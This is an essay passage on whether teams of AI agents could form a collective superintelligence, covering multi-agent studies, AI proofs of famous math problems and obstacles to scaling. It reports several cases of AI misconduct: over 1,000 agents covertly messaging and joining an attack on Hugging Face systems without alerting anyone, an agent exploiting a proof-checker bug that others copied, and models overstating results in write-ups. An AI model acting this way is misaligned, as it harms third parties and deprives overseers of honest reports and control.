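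Outside their usual work, the same agents trusted each other less as training went on. In a game called the stag hunt, eight copies each chose between a safe small reward and a larger one that they would receive only if at least six of them chose it. Early in training, they chose the larger reward 98 per cent of the time. By the end, they chose it only 56 per cent of the time, and the group succeeded in about half of the rounds. Their written reasoning cited the risk that the others might not cooperate, although all the others were running the same model, and it did not become more selfish. In another game, agents could contribute to a common fund. They gave at least 94 per cent of what they had when they could punish those who did not contribute. Without punishment, they gave only about half by the end of training.

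*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models on tasks where agents could help the group at no loss to themselves. All were told to maximise the group's revenue, but OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Several of the capable models withheld information with nothing to gain from it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and clear procedures roughly doubled the performance of models that were willing to cooperate but less competent.

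These games are artificial, and developers may be able to train away the failures they show. But the results are evidence against assuming that copies of a model will cooperate automatically. Two copies with the same parameters still have different information, and neither can predict with certainty what the other will do.

### No comparison with an expert collective

The controlled studies compare teams of agents with other agents, not with large groups of human experts, so they don't test whether a team is superintelligent. A team could beat a single agent by 20 points and still be worse than one competent professional. If a single agent already outperformed every human group, a team could do the same without improving on that agent.

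The agents in these studies are far less capable than those the argument for collective superintelligence assumes. Working alone, Avalon-M1-Mini scored 21.4 per cent on professional work, and with eight hires it scored 37.0 per cent. Its developers chose a model well short of the most capable ones partly for safety. Results from such a system are only weak evidence of whether teamwork would help one that could do nearly any job as well as a person.

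The experiments are also much smaller than the system Genewein and colleagues imagine, in which tens of thousands of experts spend ten years on one problem. The largest controlled group had 128 agents, and the longest tasks took 12 hours. OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once, in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, but this was an attempt to solve a problem, not to compare ways of working.

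In an experiment on that scale, paying 30,000 experts $200,000 a year for ten years would cost $60 billion for a single problem. Researchers could begin with a few dozen experts and a problem that takes a month, but they would then have to predict how a large group would perform from the small group's results, and the experiments with agents suggest that such predictions are unreliable. Avalon's score on olympiad proofs nearly doubled with two hires but fell when the number of hires went from four to eight.

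## What AI systems have done that people had not

OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had been stuck on for about 90 years, and the agents solved it. The group was nearly 80 times as large as the largest team in the controlled studies. This result looks more like the collective superintelligence that Bostrom described than any other so far, but it is unclear how much the group's size contributed.

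### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν is its viscosity, and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The second equation means that fluid neither piles up nor thins out anywhere.

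Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a *singularity*, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions to the equations of fluid motion exist in a generalised sense, but nobody could tell whether they always stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose this as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

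The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. Versions A and B say that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. Versions C and D say that a smooth start and a smooth force can lead to a breakdown. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats at regular intervals in space.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its system proved statements C and D of the problem, which say that a fluid acted on by a smooth force can break down. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and the force stirs it into a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches "like spaghetti". The vortex speeds up as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equation all grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining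 force stays smooth. Statement A, which allows no force, could still be true, so the proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a solution with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. But combining the layers made the force messy, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI systems took this remaining step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told the magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

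### What the researchers and the agents did

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set agents running the new model to work on all the unsolved ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers divided them into groups, within which agents could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of each problem, so some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth while others tried to disprove it.

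The first success was on an easier problem, when nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations can develop a singularity even without an outside force. The researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof, and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

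One group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, had the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean and checking it.

By this account, the researchers directed the work. They chose the problem, decided when to stop working on the others, and made sure that groups heard of each other's progress. They also made the best-judged decision of the week, which was to bet on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result. The agents produced the mathematics, and the prompts that passed insights between groups drew on the agents' own results.

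Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, described how its agents work together in an interview that 林 (2026) translated into Chinese in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说*. OpenAI gives the agents only a few basic tools, chiefly the ability to send any other agent a message that goes straight into the text that agent is working from. OpenAI does not appoint a lead agent to hand out subtasks, but a hierarchy emerged anyway, including something like middle managers. Brown added that training had given the model some sense of how to communicate, and that it had also absorbed a lot about organisations from human writing.

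The origin of the idea is disputed. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI models to find singularities in the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, agreed that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method but denied that anyone had given the agents the pair's prompts or proofs. OpenAI says it cannot rule out an indirect influence, because anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have helped improve its models.

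The dispute matters a great deal for who deserves credit, but less for what the agents can do. The work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was already public, so the agents could have found the general approach on their own. Nobody else had a verified proof for Navier–Stokes, so the last step was new regardless of any hints the model had picked up.

### What 10,000 agents added

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents and 88 hours, that is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 a second, and one message per agent every 20 minutes. In *Noam Brown* (2026), his interview with the OpenAI researcher, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the total at about 4,000 years of full-time human thinking.

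The cost, which Bubeck estimated at several million dollars, was low for a problem of this importance. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

None of this shows what one agent could have done. Zarov and colleagues, citing Patel's interview, say that nobody attempted a single-agent run. In 林's translation, Brown says that OpenAI doesn't know how long a single agent would have needed, because it has not done the experiment. He would give multi-agent methods less than 10 per cent of the credit for the success, which he attributes mainly to a very strong general model that could think for a long time and in parallel.

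Brown's opinion carries weight because he works on multi-agent systems and has little reason to belittle them, but it isn't a measurement. OpenAI's published curves stop at about 16 agents. On some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost, and 16 agents are slightly less efficient than that. Brown said OpenAI would have to study 64, 128 and 256 agents before it could say much about 10,000.

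It is also hard to divide the credit between the model and the team when the result needed both. One agent writing 50 tokens a second, the rate Zarov and colleagues assumed in their own comparisons, would need about 82 years to write all 130 billion tokens. Even if it needed only a hundredth of the tokens, because it would not have to repeat other agents' work or read their messages, it would take ten months. Working in parallel was therefore probably essential to finishing in four days, whether or not it improved the ideas.

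OpenAI could run another, quicker control by giving the problem to 10,000 agents that never communicate and using Lean to check whether any of them had a correct proof. This would cost about as much as the original run. If the separate agents succeeded, the team's advantage would have come from its number of attempts. If they failed several times while communicating groups succeeded, that would be strong evidence that teamwork helped, because each separate agent would be just as capable and have just as much computing.

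The Euler proof is the only other evidence of how much team size matters. If its roughly 100 agents wrote at a similar rate, they would have produced about 700 million tokens in 50 hours, around half a per cent of the Navier–Stokes total, yet they solved a famous open problem. That fits Brown's view that the model mattered most. But the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler proof to build on, so the two problems are not independent tests of team size.

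### Other mathematical results

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was an even more famous problem than Navier–Stokes. It concerns the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, those with a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis says that wherever the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of *s* is exactly one half. This limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for estimating that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

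In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but made unexpected progress on a related question, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent.

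On 20 November, a little over three months after that report, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had a full proof. The human contribution was larger than in the Navier–Stokes case. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the mathematics, then steered the work towards a setting where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The credit goes to one mathematician and a model rather than to a large team of agents. This resembles the close partnership between people and machines that Good expected before the first ultraintelligent machine.

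Alpöge posted the proof on his website as about 17 million lines of computer code, written in Lean, rather than as an ordinary paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. A computer can therefore confirm that the hypothesis is true, but the argument is too long for any person to read in full.

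Earlier, in July, Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture says that if a certain measure of how a function built from polynomials stretches space is the same everywhere, and not zero, then another polynomial function can undo it. A counterexample is hard to find but easy to check by calculating the stretching and showing that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding comes down to knowing what to ask, and that this might keep people involved in mathematics. Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind, so he was well placed to know what to ask.

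OpenAI released two more results on 24 November. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, says they solve the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity such as profit under limits such as the available labour and materials, when the quantity and the limits are all linear functions of the variables. The first result is an algorithm for solving these problems. The number of arithmetic steps it needs grows only moderately with the number of variables and limits, and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

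The second result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The limits in a linear programming problem define a many-sided shape, and the best answer lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, the most popular method of linear programming, moves along the edges from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a fairly short route always exists. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) discusses the AI solution, which has passed Lean's checks. Together, the two results mean that there is a fast method for every problem of this kind, but on some shapes no method that moves along the edges can be fast.

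OpenAI presented both as solutions by AI. They are evidence of what its models can do, but without a comparison with a single agent, they can't show whether a team of agents does better. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes work.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists work by GPT-6 Astra in high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and combinatorics. Opinions of AI's mathematical work have risen. After earlier AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, Terence Tao compared the systems to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test without understanding it deeply (repeated in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). After Claude's work on the zeros of the zeta function, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios that AI could do interesting research of its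 own and not just solve the specific problems people gave it.

### Medical diagnosis

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes the best evidence from a field where answers are harder to check, a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. An AI system called MAI-DxO and general physicians worked through simulated cases. They had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis, as a doctor does with a real patient.

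On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI system was right 83 per cent of the time, while physicians who could use reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent. This smaller gap is more relevant to patients, since few of them have diseases as unusual as those in the journal's cases.

The title of Microsoft's article claims more than the study shows. The study compared the AI system with individual generalists, but a hospital would call in specialists for a very hard case, so the system was not tested against the best that medicine can do. Doctors had eventually solved every one of the published cases, which is why there was a correct diagnosis to score the answers against. The system was therefore 17 points behind the profession as a whole on the hard cases, when doctors had all the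 time and tests they needed. To do better than the profession, it would have to solve cases that specialists could not, and somebody would then have to establish that its diagnoses were right.

### Research without a fixed question

AI systems have done worse when they had to come up with a good idea themselves and then judge it. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a new way of training AI. The target was a method that human researchers had recently devised and that was new to the models. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method was not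 new to them.

This failure is informative because anyone can run a training method and measure the gain. A reliable way to check the answer was therefore not enough for Claude Fable 5 to succeed, even though it had helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

Brown has suggested a reason, according to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, another Chinese account of the interview. Brown thinks that progress in mathematics is limited almost entirely by thinking, whereas AI research also needs experiments. Many of these have to happen one after another, because a researcher must train a model and see how it does before deciding what to try next, and extra agents can't shorten that wait.

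Money may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI spent roughly a thousand times as much on Navier–Stokes as Epoch AI spent on its test, and used a stronger model. Epoch AI's test covered one method, so it is weak evidence of how often such systems would succeed across the field.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents an even more open task, which was to investigate two research questions from start to finish when nobody had yet published the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had done the original two studies then judged the results and rejected both. Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on work that competes with their own. Still, the agents could carry out the research without producing anything an expert would accept, and people often treat these two abilities as one.

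### Decisions about money and aims

The evidence on decision-making is thinner than the evidence on reasoning, and it is less flattering to AI. Betting is a convenient test because it requires both a forecast and a decision about how much to risk. The benchmark KellyBench shares its name with a rule that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. For a bet that pays *b* times the stake if it wins, with a probability *p* of winning, the share of one's money to risk is

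*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

If a gambler has a 55 per cent chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it, the best stake under the Kelly criterion is 10 per cent of the gambler's money each time. The money then grows by about half a per cent per bet in the long run. If the gambler risks 20 per cent, the money does not grow at all, even though the forecasts are just as good. A superhuman forecaster could therefore still go broke by betting too much.

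Avalon-M1-Mini lost far more of its money on KellyBench with eight hired agents than alone, and hiring had mixed effects when it ran the simulated business in YC-Bench. These results show that adding agents to a model with poor judgement about money can make its losses worse. The tests used a medium-sized model and had no human group for comparison, so the scores are not evidence of how well the strongest models would run a business.

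A decision can also fail because it serves the wrong end. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing one at a time found a way to leave each other messages and joined in an attack on systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,000 agents took part, and none alerted a human. Brown, in 林's translation, blames the model rather than the number of agents, because the model had learned to pursue its reward and reporting the attack would have got in the way. The agents coordinated impressively on a terrible decision. Less than two months later, agents from the same company disproved a 90-year-old belief about fluids.

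### Whether superintelligence has already arrived

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said in July 2026 that superhuman intelligence was already here. The case for this is stronger now, because both Millennium problems were solved later that year. It is also stronger than the case for earlier claims, which rested on systems built for one job each, such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Brown describes the model used on the Navier–Stokes problem as a general one, and a model of the same kind can write software or draft a contract.

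The other reading is that these are superhuman results in particular fields. A mathematician quoted by Scientific American compared the AI work on fluids to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue played chess better than any person but could do nothing else. The comparison is unfair to a general model, which is useful at nearly everything, but such a model can be useful at a task without being better at it than people are.

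The two sides can accept all the same results. They disagree about whether a system that handles a wide range of tasks must be superhuman at all of them or only at some. Achiam is right if some is enough, but wrong if it must be all, because people were better than the models at inventing a training method, and the agents' research did not satisfy the experts who judged it.

The older definitions lead to a similar conclusion. Good's machine must surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, so a single clear exception rules a system out, and Epoch AI's test is such an exception for the models that took it. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires superiority in practically every field, which allows a few exceptions. But he named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Of these, only scientific creativity has much evidence of AI superiority, and most of that evidence comes from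 mathematics.

The results are harder to interpret when compared with the expert collective. The agents succeeded at Navier–Stokes where everyone else had failed, but nobody has ever organised tens of thousands of experts to work on that problem for ten years. Such a group would put in about 300,000 years of work, and by Patel's estimate the agents did the equivalent of 4,000. The agents could also read everything published up to 2026, while the experts in the definition have only the knowledge of 2010, more than a decade before Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed their method. The experts might have found something like it, or they might have spent ten years trying to prove that fluids stay smooth, as most specialists then believed.

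A superintelligence in this sense must also outperform the best human groups reliably. OpenAI's agents started on all six of the Millennium problems that were still open and solved one, although the researchers took agents off the other five before they had much chance of solving them. Companies announce the problems their systems solve and have less reason to list the ones they don't. Without a full list of attempts, nobody can tell whether a system that has solved one great problem would beat the best human group on the next.

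Of the definitions of superintelligence, the one under which people add nothing is the furthest from being met. Alpöge guided the work to the setting in which the Riemann proof succeeded. OpenAI's researchers chose which problems their agents should work on, and two mathematicians in Madrid had spent years on the approach that the Navier–Stokes proof completed. These people contributed a tiny share of the total hours of thought, but there is no evidence that the AI systems would have reached the results as soon without them.

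## Obstacles that more copies may not remove

More copies of an AI system can make more attempts at a problem and spend more hours working on it. That may not help if the problem needs a concept none of the copies can form, an experiment that takes a year, a judgement nobody can check, or more computation than the world could ever supply.

Some of these obstacles matter more for superintelligence than others. A superintelligence in the strict sense has to beat the expert collective, so an obstacle that holds people back just as much would usually slow progress without preventing superintelligence. But if people already do a task about as well as possible, no system can beat them by much.

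### The abstraction barrier

An AI system trained mainly on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the *abstraction barrier* and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner.

The hypothesis rests on an argument about consciousness. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that a physical process is a computation only under a description that somebody gives it. For example, the voltage in a chip varies continuously, and somebody has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. Lerchner says this "mapmaker" must be an agent with experiences. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which summarises the argument, the mapmaker has to specify what counts as input and output too. If only an experiencing agent can turn the world into symbols, a program that just manipulates symbols supposedly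 can't discover a basic concept that is missing from them.

That last step is doubtful. Even if people give a program's symbols their meaning, the program could define a new quantity, and physicists could test whether using that quantity improves their predictions. The test would work whether or not the program experienced anything. The claim that this barrier exists therefore needs evidence about what AI systems can and can't do.

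Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but nobody alive in 1650 could have done it either. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. A group thinking 1,000 times faster than people could fit those 228 years of thought into 12 weeks, but it would still lack the observations. Astronomers needed more than a century of records to establish that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and explaining this discrepancy became one of the first tests of Einstein's theory. The thought experiment therefore doesn't separate a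 lack of concepts from a lack of data.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer version in 2025. He asked whether an AI system could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s, and said the answer was clearly no. Developers could test this by training a model only on older text. But far less text survives from before 1905 than is used to train current models, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data.

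The mathematical proofs of 2026 are more direct evidence, and some of them look like recombinations of existing ideas. According to the cycle double cover conjecture, if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Spencer, in *ai solves 50 year old maths problem*, says that OpenAI's proof contains "no new maths". Its main idea, a way of using eight colours, dates from the 1970s, and the agents just worked harder at applying it. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects more such cases, because experts and students may avoid a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

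OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems computers can't solve even approximately, is harder to dismiss. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), published her summary of the proof in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*. In it, she identifies the innovation as a new code, a systematic way of writing information with redundancy. She calls it "Hadamard with a noise test", after a code that specialists already knew. In an earlier message that Aaronson quoted, she had called the construction "completely new" and "some alien craziness". Henry Yuen had a similar experience with an AI proof in quantum information. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the proof starts where his 2016 paper left off but goes beyond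 the limitations of his strategy.

The Unique Games proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released together in October. Aaronson reports that the company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, which implies a success rate of roughly 9 per cent. After an earlier AI result, Aaronson had considered the idea that AI might be picking "medium-hanging fruits" that mathematicians had missed for accidental reasons. The success rate fits that idea, but it would also fit a model that occasionally forms new concepts.

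Genewein and colleagues use Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing way of thinking, and transformative creativity changes the way of thinking itself. They place most AI achievements, including new theorems, in the first two categories. The new code is exploratory, and it is strong evidence against the claim that AI can only rearrange known pieces. But people had stated the problem precisely in existing concepts, and Lean could check the answer. The proofs don't test whether AI can form a concept such as force from raw observations.

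A million copies would help with that task if each had even a tiny chance of finding the concept and the group could recognise it. If their training rules the concept out, they will all fail. Genewein and colleagues reply that a collective might go far beyond human level even if its members could not, but this is most plausible for problems that existing concepts can solve. A more direct remedy is to train systems through interaction instead of on human text. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. However, chess has exact rules and every game gives an immediate result, which the physical world doesn't provide.

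The abstraction barrier could prevent superintelligence. People have formed new concepts, and they would keep that advantage if AI systems could not do the same. How much this matters depends on how many tasks need a new concept. Most research can be done with existing concepts, but some of the most important research requires new ones.

### Experiments take real time

New scientific ideas have to be tested in the physical world. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems might propose physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but how quickly these can be confirmed depends on how fast chemicals react and organisms grow.

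Suppose a project takes a year of thinking followed by a one-year trial. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the first year shrinks to about nine hours, but the trial still takes a year, so the whole project is just under twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law applied to research, where more computing can't shorten the experiments.

Better thinking can help more than faster thinking, because it can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a project needs five rounds, each with a year of thought and a one-year trial, for a total of ten years. Thinking 1,000 times faster would cut this to just over five years. If a more capable group thought that fast and also chose so well that its first trial succeeded, it would finish in just over one year. The group could save almost as much time by running all five trials at once, if it could design them all in advance and had the funding.

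Simulations can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, for example, predicts many protein structures that laboratories would otherwise have to measure. But a simulation's accuracy depends on the knowledge built into it, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate new organisms, economies or long-range weather accurately enough to do without observation. AI systems that design a better chip also have to wait for a factory to make it. The need for observation and manufacturing could limit self-improving AI systems to the pace of ordinary empirical science.

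People have to wait for the same trials, so this obstacle would slow a superintelligence but not prevent one. It also makes the tenfold speed advantage in the strict definition hard to apply. If a problem that takes people ten years needs three two-year trials in a row, nothing can solve it in less than six years. On such problems, AI systems and people have to be compared by the quality of their results.

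### Errors that spread through a group

A group of agents proving theorems can use a proof checker to discard bad work. No similar tool can check in advance whether a merger will succeed or a constitution will last. Much of the agents' evidence on such questions may be what other agents say.

Economists have a simple model of how this can go wrong. Agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has private evidence that points to the correct answer 60 per cent of the time, and sees the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If the first two agree, the third should follow them even if its own evidence disagrees, because it is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after that has the same reason to follow. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. When each agent's evidence is right with probability *p*, the group therefore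 settles on the correct answer with probability

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²),

which is 69 per cent when *p* is 0.6. A million agents do no better than a few dozen. If 101 of them had voted without seeing each other's answers, their majority would have been right 98 per cent of the time. Every agent in the model reasons sensibly, but after the first few answers, nobody adds any information.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested how influence spreads among real AI agents. The researchers ran 4,400 simulations with four models from OpenAI and Google. Each simulation copied the links among 18 to 42 Twitter users and replaced each user with an agent. One agent argued for a policy statement over ten rounds, while the others could post, comment, repost or do nothing. After each round, the researchers measured the other agents' support for the statement on a scale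 from 0 to 1.

In the four sparser networks, 69 to 83 per cent of the agents moved at least a tenth of the scale towards the persuader. In the most densely connected network, only 22 to 52 per cent did, so more links did not always spread an opinion further. Agents with no instructions to persuade anyone also passed on the persuader's influence, though more weakly than the persuader did. They rarely said in their posts that they had changed their views, so a supervisor who read only the posts would have missed much of the change.

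Adding a second persuader who argued the opposite left the agents' average views much closer to the answer the model gives when asked without context. If the same happens with factual questions, a debate among copies may mostly restore the model's original answer. That would help against a single misleading agent but not against a mistake that all the copies share.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about errors, because policy statements have no correct answer and stronger models now exist. It also measured associations between what agents saw and how their views changed, but did not prove that each message caused the change.

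A flawed verifier may not stop a bad idea from spreading. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and others, in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents quickly adopted the trick. Some agents, without being asked, told the others that this was cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers concluded that the objecting agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or contact the people running the experiment.

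In the case study, communication spread both the cheating and the objections to it. Scientific American describes combining many AI systems that communicate as a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references. Kim and colleagues found that a lead agent that checked the work greatly reduced the spread of errors. These methods depend on whoever is checking being able to recognise a mistake.

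The expert collective can also follow a confident member into error, but its members have different educations and experiences, so some may notice what the others miss. Copies that share a mistaken belief are less likely to notice it. On questions without a verifier, shared errors could therefore keep a group of copies below the strict threshold. Developers can at least reduce the danger of cascades by making agents answer separately before they talk.

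### Problems that are hard for any computer

Some problems have so many possible solutions that extra agents barely help. Suppose a planner has to set on-off switches to meet a long list of conditions. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings to check. If one AI system can check every setting of 50 switches in a day, a million copies can manage about 70. If each copy then runs 10,000 times faster, the group can manage 83, a gain of 33 switches from ten billion times as much computing.

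A better method can achieve more than a bigger group. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes 3-SAT, a version of the problem in which each condition involves at most three switches. With a method from 1985, each extra switch multiplies the work by about 1.62 instead of 2. Many researchers assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that under any method, the work would still grow by some fixed factor above 1 with each extra switch. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published AI proofs that the hypothesis is false.

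The new methods still don't make the problem easy. Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for *n* switches. Taken literally, that formula gives about 10¹⁶⁵ steps for 1,000 switches, compared with 10²⁰⁹ for the 1985 method and 10³⁰¹ for checking every setting. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) also says that the result doesn't provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

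Whether P equals NP is also an open question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time method exists for 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

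AI systems have also proved that some limits are real. A month after the hypothesis was resolved, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP does not equal VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P and NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the result with two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A computer can find the determinant with a moderate number of additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the grid's size, *n*. Anthropic's lower bound, exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)), is only slightly above polynomial, while the best known method takes about 2^*n* steps. The number of steps actually required could lie anywhere between the two, but even a superintelligence could not calculate the permanent with only polynomially many additions and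 multiplications.

The usual reply is that an approximate answer is often good enough. Genewein and colleagues note that no computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because the number of possible games is too large, yet programs play far better than people. They say a limit would matter in practice only if it applied to problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and that theorists know much less about those.

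The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture provides such a limit. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies just 1 per cent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can do this for every list.

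The conjecture also has consequences for more practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage in every case is NP-hard. So if the conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, even a superintelligence could not find a fast method with a better guarantee. It might still do much better on the networks people care about, because such limits concern the worst cases.

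Computational limits apply to people as well as machines, so they would not stop a superintelligence from outperforming the expert collective. They would still restrict how much it could achieve, and extra copies would help particularly little with problems where these limits apply.

### Whether intelligence is the main limit

Some sceptics think people who expect superintelligence misunderstand intelligence or exaggerate what it can do. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence is always tied to a situation. A human brain develops to control a human body in a human society and would probably cope badly in an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He said most of what people can do comes from the language, books and tools that civilisation gives them, so a brilliant person raised outside any culture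 would not invent modern science. In his view, a better brain would not free a machine from the limits of its surroundings.

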